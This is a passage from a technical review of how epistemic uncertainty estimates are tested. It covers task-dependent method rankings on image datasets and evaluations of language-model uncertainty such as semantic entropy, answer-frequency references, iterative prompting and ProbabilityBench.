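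They fitted one model to 50 training points and assumed that inputs from the whole range would occur equally often. For each task, they then selected the 20 per cent of inputs with the highest ideal score.

| Task | Ideal score | Selected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Noise variance plus squared error of the predicted mean | The noisy region |
| Regret | Squared error of the predicted mean | Places where the fitted curve misses the true one |
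| Out-of-distribution detection | Uniform density divided by training density | Places with sparse training data |
| Active learning, information | ½ log(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance) | Inputs where the model is uncertain and labels are precise |
| Active learning, error reduction | Expected fall in squared error over the whole range | Inputs whose labels would most improve the predictions overall |

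The noise formula explains the first row. Above x = 0.8, the noise variance alone exceeds 1.6. The true function stays between about −1 and 1, so a model that predicted zero everywhere would have a squared error of at most about 1 against it. Total risk is therefore highest on the right, even if the model misses every oscillation on the left.

It also explains why the information score steers sampling away from the noisy region. With an epistemic variance of 0.5, one label provides about 2.7 nats of information at x = 0.13, where the noise variance is 0.002, but only 0.09 nats at x = 0.9, where the noise variance is 2.6.

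Abstention and regret shared about 41 per cent of their selected inputs, probably because noisy labels also pull the fitted curve away from the truth. Abstention shared at most 2 per cent with any other task. Pairs without abstention shared at most about 52 per cent.

Apart from the dip around 0.4, the training density rises in proportion to x, so only about two of the 50 training points lie below 0.2. The fast-varying region is therefore also sparse, and high regret there comes from both the fast variation and the lack of data.

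### Fourteen methods compared

Paplhám and colleagues then tested whether real methods also rank differently across the tasks. They compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, and 15 on the eight DCIC datasets, mostly using implementations from the *probly* library. Within each dataset, they ranked the methods by their performance on each task and computed the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others.

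The second column below gives the correlation between regret rankings from two random seeds, a measure of how reproducible the ranking is. The last column gives the correlation between total risk and regret across the test inputs. Two values for out-of-distribution detection refer to near and far sets. The DCIC and APPA-REAL networks learned from the full distribution of annotators' labels, and the CIFAR-10 networks from one label per image.

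| Dataset | Two seeds | Out-of-distribution detection | Active learning | Abstention | Total risk and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Benthic | 0.71 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MiceBone | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Pig | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Plankton | 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| QualityMRI | 0.02 | 0.00 | not run | −0.27 | 0.12 |
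| Treeversity#1 | 0.68 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Turkey | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The regret rankings on Plankton, QualityMRI and Turkey are too unstable to interpret. On the other five DCIC datasets, the median correlation with regret is 0.21 for out-of-distribution detection, −0.06 for active learning and 0.81 for abstention.

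Near and far out-of-distribution detection ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10H, so passing both tests is little more evidence than passing one.

With only 14 methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero. A measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.65. The results on CIFAR-10H therefore rule out close agreement but not moderate agreement. The evidence that regret and active learning really differ is stronger, because their correlation is close to zero on nearly every dataset with a stable ranking.

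The next table shows how six methods rank on CIFAR-10H, with log loss used for abstention and regret. SWAG samples networks from a distribution fitted to snapshots of the weights late in training. DDU uses feature density, as described earlier.

| Method | Near sets | Far sets | Active learning | Abstention | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
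| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 9 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| NatPN | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

A developer who used out-of-distribution detection to choose a method for identifying regret would reject SWAG, even though it was the second best at identifying regret. The error can be larger on other data. On DCIC, DDU had the highest average AUROC, 0.92, but its normalised regret area was 0.95, close to the random value of 1.

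The evidential network ranked first on normalised area, which measures only how well a method orders its own regrets. Without normalisation, its regret area was the largest of all 14 methods, at 0.81, compared with 0.11 for SWAG and 0.14 for the deep ensemble. It was good at identifying its worst predictions, but a user who acted on the accepted ones would still have had much more regret than with the ensemble. It also fell to thirteenth place in the regret ranking under Brier loss.

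### Why abstention usually agrees with regret

Abstention and regret rank inputs the same way if total risk and regret rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69 per cent of total risk for the median method, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across the images. A score that ranks the images well by total risk therefore also ranks them well by regret.

On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs, how well the method rankings by regret and by abstention agreed depended on the training labels. When the networks learned from one label per image, regret was 59 per cent of total risk and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. When they learned from the full label distributions of the same images, their predictions came closer to the annotators' frequencies, regret fell to 23 per cent of total risk, and the correlation fell to 0.25. BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share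 most of their weights, then ranked first by regret and seventh by abstention, while PostNet, another relative of evidential networks, ranked eleventh by regret and first by abstention.

The close agreement on CIFAR-10H also weakens that dataset as a test of the epistemic estimate. For 13 of the 14 methods, the aleatoric estimate ordered the log-loss regret slightly or clearly better than the epistemic estimate. The deep ensemble's normalised areas, for example, were 0.45 and 0.48. An evaluator who looked only at the epistemic score would not notice that the supposedly irrelevant aleatoric estimate performed better. Reporting the aleatoric estimate as a control would reveal this, just as a feature distance can serve as a control in out-of-distribution detection.

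### Why the true regret can choose poor labels

If active learning tested epistemic uncertainty, defined as regret, a program that knew the true regret should be excellent at choosing which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues could check this on seven DCIC datasets because the pool images also had repeated labels.

When each acquired image came with its full label distribution, choosing images by true regret changed average accuracy by −2.8 to +1.4 per cent relative to choosing at random. With one label per image, choosing by true regret was worse than random for every seed on six of the seven datasets, by up to 7.4 per cent. Choosing by ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, gave higher average accuracy than choosing by true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

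The main reason is that regret describes the current prediction at one input, whereas the value of a label depends on how retraining changes predictions everywhere. The poor results with single labels probably have another cause. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators call an animal a cat and 40 per cent a dog, while the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. The log-loss regret is high, at 1.18 nats. But the experiment provided only the most frequent label, "cat", which would teach the network almost nothing because it already predicted "cat" with near certainty.

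Averaging over rounds also hides changes during training. With one label per image, selecting by true regret gave higher final accuracy than random choice on five of the seven datasets, although on four of those five its average accuracy across rounds was lower. On the Turkey dataset, for example, final accuracy was 85.5 per cent with true regret and 82.9 per cent with random choice. A developer who only needs the final model might therefore prefer a score that ranks lower on the usual average.

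The failure is not universal. On APPA-REAL, choosing by true regret led to a lower average error than random choice for all 14 methods. In ten cases, however, choosing by the method's own epistemic or total estimate led to an even lower error.

The researchers also compared 31 ways of choosing images for the same network on CIFAR-10, to separate the quality of the labels from the quality of the estimate. Under log loss, higher average accuracy correlated at 0.76 with lower average regret, but only at 0.17 with how well the epistemic estimate ordered that regret. A good result in active learning is therefore evidence that the final models predict well, but much weaker evidence that their uncertainty estimates are right.

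### Limits of the comparison

Paplhám and colleagues treat the annotators' label frequencies as the true distribution, which has the problems described in the previous section. They used one architecture per dataset and three random seeds, or five on APPA-REAL. All ten datasets consist of images, so it is unclear whether the rankings would hold for text or tables of measurements.

The tasks also used different amounts of training data. The CIFAR-10 networks in the regret ranking were trained on 45,000 images, while those in active learning had at most 10,000. Fellaji and Pennerath found that some methods' epistemic estimates behave differently with small training sets, so part of the disagreement could come from training-set size rather than the task. Measuring regret and label choice at the same training-set sizes would help separate the two effects.

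The correlations also depend on the choice of loss. Under Brier loss and 0/1 loss, the correlation between regret and out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, higher than under log loss. The correlation with active learning remained low, at 0.24 and 0.05.

### One test per decision, or several tests for one notion

Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers must state which decision an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is meant to support and evaluate it for that decision. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier take the same position in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning: One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025). Hüllermeier co-wrote both papers, so their conclusions are not independent.

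*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* provides a theoretical basis for this position. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the model's beliefs, given a set of possible actions and a loss for each outcome. This uncertainty equals the variance under squared loss for a predicted number, and the entropy under log loss for a predicted distribution.

Different decisions give different measures of uncertainty. Suppose missing a disease carries a loss of 10 and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 1. For a patient with a 0.05 probability of disease, the best action is not to treat, and the expected loss is 0.5. For a patient with a probability of 0.5, the best action is to treat, and the expected loss is also 0.5. The uncertainty for this decision is therefore the same for both patients, although the entropies are 0.29 bits and 1 bit. More data is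 valuable to the extent that it reduces this expected loss, so a test based on entropy could favour the wrong patients.

The alternative is to keep one general notion of epistemic uncertainty and require an estimate to pass several tests. Some researchers defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a paper by Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable". Defending the distinction does not commit anyone to a particular set of tests, but Hüllermeier has worked on both subjects, which suggests that the two positions are compatible.

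The practical reason to run several tests is that a developer who publishes a general-purpose method cannot know every decision users will base on it. Several tests can also expose a fault serious enough to matter for almost any use. NatPN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.26 for near sets and 0.22 for far sets, and its normalised regret area was 1.86, so its epistemic estimate ranked inputs worse than chance in both tasks. Reversing its scores would have raised the two AUROCs to 0.74 and 0.78.

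Running several tests is less helpful for choosing among methods without such faults. DDU ranks thirteenth for a user who buys labels and fifth for one who consults experts, but averaging each method's ranks across tasks would give both users the same recommendation. If the decision is known, the user should give most weight to the test that matches it and use the others to look for faults.

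## Testing language models

A large language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a predicted distribution. Most of the earlier tests are hard to apply to such a model. Its training text is vast and often undisclosed, so an evaluator may not know which facts that text contains. Researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between two questions, and many questions have several right answers. Retraining a large model dozens of times to get a reference distribution is too expensive.

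Researchers have found partial substitutes, many of which start by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. The entropy of the group frequencies is called semantic entropy.

### Invented names and events after the training cutoff

The simplest input far from the training data is a question about something that does not exist. An evaluator can write pairs of questions with the same wording, one about a well-documented botanist and one about an invented botanist, and compute the AUROC of the model's uncertainty score for telling them apart. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models asked about a possibly fictional person tend to fabricate a coherent answer, but this illustration does not show how often an uncertainty score would be high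 for such questions.

Like detection tests with images of new classes, the test has the weakness that its questions have no right answer from which to compute regret. The evaluator also has to count refusals separately. If a model answers "I have no record of this person" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model had given the same fabricated birth year ten times.

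Questions about events after the training cutoff have right answers that the model may not know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes training data as a finite snapshot of a growing set of facts, and argues that a model is likely to fabricate an answer when the fact is missing. But a model can sometimes answer these questions correctly. It may be able to predict the result of a one-sided election, and new text often reports old facts. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia articles created after its models' cutoff so that the models could not have memorised the text, but such an article may describe a nineteenth-century bridge that many older pages mention. A fair test needs facts that were new and unpredictable, and a model without access to web search.

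### How often a fact occurs in the training text

How often a fact appears in the training text is a more gradual measure of nearness. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) summarises two studies from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions rises with the number of relevant training documents, and Mallen and colleagues found that a model's memory is more reliable for popular subjects. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty should therefore usually be lower for facts that appear often.

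*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from the questions and answers occur in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. When the task was to extract the answer from a given passage, the frequency of the model's answer in the corpus was a strong indicator of whether the answer was true.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) counts how often the people, places and other entities named in a question occur in the pretraining data, and looks up documents if the average count is below 1,000. The average can be high even when one of the names is rare. If a question mentions a botanist who occurs 5 times and a country that occurs 10 million times, the average is about 5 million, so no documents are looked up. Applying the threshold to the lowest count instead would avoid this problem.

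*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether language models, including GPT-5.2, could give the numeric codes of medical concepts. The models sometimes gave codes that do not exist. The share of such answers for a concept was almost uncorrelated with the concept's frequency (−0.04). However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from the models' training text. Such summaries name diseases in words, so a concept can be common in them even if its code is rare in the training text.

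Even an exact count would not fully measure a model's knowledge. *When the Wrong Key Wins* points out that a model may answer each part of a question correctly and still give the wrong entity when the parts appear together. In such cases, high uncertainty about a common fact can be correct.

### A coin toss and an obscure birth year

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether the next toss of a fair coin will land heads or tails, and whether a little-known botanist was born in 1871 or 1872. The model divides its answers equally in both cases, but only its uncertainty about the botanist is epistemic. The true distribution for the coin is 50/50, so the model's regret is zero. The botanist was born in one particular year, so the model's regret on that question is 1 bit.

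The table shows how several scores treat the two questions. Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed iterative prompting, which repeats the question with one of the model's earlier answers offered as a possibility and measures how much the new answer depends on it. In the example, the model still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after seeing "heads", but repeats a suggested year with a probability of 0.9.

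| Score | Coin toss | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Stated probability of being right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information across several models | 0 if all predict 50/50 | Up to 1 bit if they favour different years, 0 if all predict 50/50 |
| Entropy of a larger model's answers | 1 bit | 0 if it knows the year, 1 bit if it is equally unsure |
| Iterative prompting (mutual information between answers) | 0 | 0.53 bits |

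The first two scores cannot distinguish the question about the year from the one about the coin. The third can do so only if the models make different predictions about the year, the fourth only if the larger model predicts the year correctly, and the fifth only if suggesting an answer changes the model's prediction about the year but not about the coin.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the first result. For any prediction over K answers, the regret is zero if the true distribution equals the prediction. It is at least log K if the true distribution puts all its probability on the answer the model considers least likely, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. No function of the prediction alone can distinguish these two cases.

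The same paper explains why semantic entropy can still do well on ordinary quizzes. If every question has one right answer, the regret is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. When entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, so the regret must be high. The regret can also be high when entropy is low, because the model may be confidently wrong, but this must be rare if the model's average loss is low.

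### Questions with estimated answer frequencies

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced a dataset of 2,042 questions with several right answers, such as who the judges were in the first season of a television show. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the highest token probability for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.82 on single-answer knowledge questions to 0.70 on the multi-answer ones. With Mistral 7B, the AUROC of entropy was 0.69 on both. The dataset lists the valid answers but not their probabilities, so it cannot be used to measure regret.

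Tomov and colleagues added estimated probabilities to 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 questions from AmbigQA, an older dataset of ambiguous questions. They changed the questions to ask for one answer, then counted how often each valid answer occurs with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. A second model checked that the passages stated the fact. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

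They then measured how often each score ranked the question with the higher regret first. The table gives results for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a 2025 model, before it was trained to follow instructions. The ensemble consists of Gemma and two other models. Ranking at random would give a value of 0.5.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
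| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Small network trained on Gemma's activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Every score, including iterative prompting, performed much closer to chance when questions had several right answers, even though Yadkori and colleagues designed iterative prompting for such questions. Tomov and colleagues attribute its failure to unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading information in the prompt.

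The ensemble can fail for a different reason. Its models can contradict each other and still have an accurate average, like the members of ensemble B earlier. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen", the ensemble has 1.58 bits of mutual information, the maximum, but less than 0.01 bits of regret.

Larger models did not solve the problem. When Gemma's size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the valid answers, so their answers are spread out and their regret is high. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) similarly finds that larger models tend to give more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. A wide spread of answers can therefore mean that a small model has learned none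 of the valid answers or that a large model has learned several.

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores even ranked regret in the wrong order. This is plausible because a model that has learned several valid answers should spread its predictions across them, while a model that always gives the same one does not match how often each answer occurs.

These results depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the true distribution. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, the estimated probabilities are 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that says "Elsa" 99 per cent of the time and "Anna" otherwise is always right, but has a regret of 0.89 nats. Such mismatches became more common after models were trained to follow instructions, because their entropy fell to zero on most questions. Tomov and colleagues count the mismatch as epistemic uncertainty, though a user who only wants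 a correct answer would not. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would reach these frequencies with unlimited data.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (*Why Don't You Know?*, 2026) tested the more practical target, whether the answer is acceptable. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third lacks information needed to answer it, so the model should ask for clarification. They compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. For each score, they rejected the answers it rated most uncertain first and measured how good that order was, with 0 meaning no better than random and 1 meaning perfect.

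On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.59 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.61. On questions with several acceptable answers, they fell to 0.43 and 0.26. All 16 scores got worse, but they still identified many wrong answers. This is compatible with the near-chance results on MAQA, because a score can help detect wrong answers without showing how far the model's probabilities are from Wikipedia's.

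Ambiguity may itself cause regret. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, find that networks learn ambiguous next-token distributions less accurately, partly because these need more capacity and more training steps. A score that measures only ambiguity could therefore rank questions by regret better than chance when their ambiguity varies. Comparing only questions with similar true entropy would remove this advantage.

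### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues used a larger model instead of answer counts to identify epistemic uncertainty. Many tokens can naturally follow "Vänern is", but the token after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly certain. They call a small model's uncertainty about the next token epistemic if a larger model is confident, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model is also unsure.

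Their main models were 2023 versions of LLaMA with 7, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They selected tokens for which the smallest model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits and a larger reference model had either almost no entropy or an entropy in the same range. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from the smallest model's internal activations. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC was 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with the 65-billion-parameter model. Using the smallest model's entropy to separate the groups gave an AUROC of only 0.54.

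The difference is large partly because the tokens were all chosen to have similar small-model entropy, which gave entropy little chance to separate them. The experiment shows that the activations contain additional information, but it doesn't show that the classifier would beat entropy by this much in ordinary use. When Ahdritz and colleagues also included tokens near the boundary between the groups, accuracy fell from about 85 to 75 per cent with the largest model as the reference. A classifier trained on Wikipedia also did worse on code, with an AUROC of about 0.8.

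A more basic limit is that the larger model may also lack the relevant fact. If neither model has learned the botanist's birth year, the test classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric-like, although a parish register could resolve it. The reference is therefore least reliable for obscure facts, where an epistemic warning would be most useful. The test also cannot be applied to the largest model available.

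### Copying a suggested answer

The same study tried a version of repeated prompting that needs no larger model to compute the score. It works as follows.

1. Take the small model's most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, write the original text followed by that candidate, a marker for a new document and the original text again.
3. Let the model predict the next token, and record the lowest entropy across the candidates.

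If the model lacks a fact, it should use the suggested token as new information and become more certain, whereas if the text has many natural continuations, one example should hardly change the prediction. This test resembles the pair method of Johnson and colleagues, but lacks the training on pairs that calibrates their estimate.

Ahdritz and colleagues first tested the idea on a small model trained on artificial questions. Some questions had a fixed answer, like a birth year, and others had a new random answer each time, like a coin flip. A suggested answer changed the model's predictions only for the fixed-answer questions, but it did so even when the suggestion was wrong. The model could also identify the kind of question from its first digit, a clue that ordinary questions do not provide.

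On real text, the method's AUROC was 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference, compared with 0.56 for entropy. In a separate comparison, leaving out the document marker reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. For the Pythia models, it was only 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy. Copying therefore depends on how readily a model copies in general, as well as on its knowledge. A model that repeats any suggestion will appear to lack knowledge about the coin, and a model that keeps giving a false birth year despite the suggestion will appear to know the year.

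### Confidence in logically related questions

Some tests need neither answer frequencies nor a second model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) checks whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability. For example, a model should be at least as confident about a director's birthplace when the question names the director as when it names only the film, because in the second case the model must also identify the director.

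In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model answered each question 16 times, and the share of matching answers was used as its confidence. The model was less confident on the easier question in 31 per cent of cases. Some of these violations may be due to chance, since a share of 0.5 estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

A violation is also ambiguous, because the model's beliefs may be inconsistent or the spread of its answers may not represent its beliefs. Matta and colleagues point out that using answer spread to measure epistemic uncertainty assumes the two are equal, although the spread comes from random sampling of tokens. Passing is weak evidence too. Scores that were almost always near certainty broke the rule in only 4.9 per cent of cases, because two values near 1 rarely differ much.

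### Exact probabilities in ProbabilityBench

*ProbabilityBench*, released in October 2026, includes simulated paper reviews and company defaults as well as the hidden-message task described earlier. Dai and colleagues gave 25 example cases with outcomes to 16 models and asked them for the probability of the outcome in new cases. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average regret on paper reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks.

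The benchmark provides a reference for calibration and for aleatoric uncertainty, which the evaluator can raise by hiding information. In the hidden-message task, for example, the lowest possible error rate is 1.9 per cent if the model is given the exact secret letter, 7.4 per cent if it is given a range of four letters and 14.5 per cent for a range of eight. A good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should rise with this error rate.

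It does not provide a ready-made test of epistemic estimates. The main experiments score only the reported probabilities. The new cases also come from the same simulations as the examples, so the experiments don't compare inputs near the examples with inputs far from them.

An evaluator could compare a model's epistemic score with the known regret on cases near to and far from the examples it was given. In the review task, the importance of each quality criterion depends on whether a paper is theoretical, empirical or applied. If the model were given examples of theoretical papers only, other theoretical papers would be near cases and applied papers would be far ones, with the regret known for both.

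The hidden-message task can also directly test whether a score separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The case description does not say which position in the identifier may contain the secret letter. Suppose the true probability is 0.765 and a model that does not know the position predicts 0.5. Its regret is 0.21 bits. Telling the model the position should remove the epistemic uncertainty, but 0.79 bits of aleatoric uncertainty would remain, because the letter could be there by coincidence.

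More examples do not always reduce a language model's regret. On paper reviews, the average regret of GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 nats with no examples to 0.411 with 50, although the effect of examples varied considerably between tasks and random seeds. An epistemic uncertainty score that fell as these examples were added would have passed a test that only requires such a fall, even though the model's regret rose.
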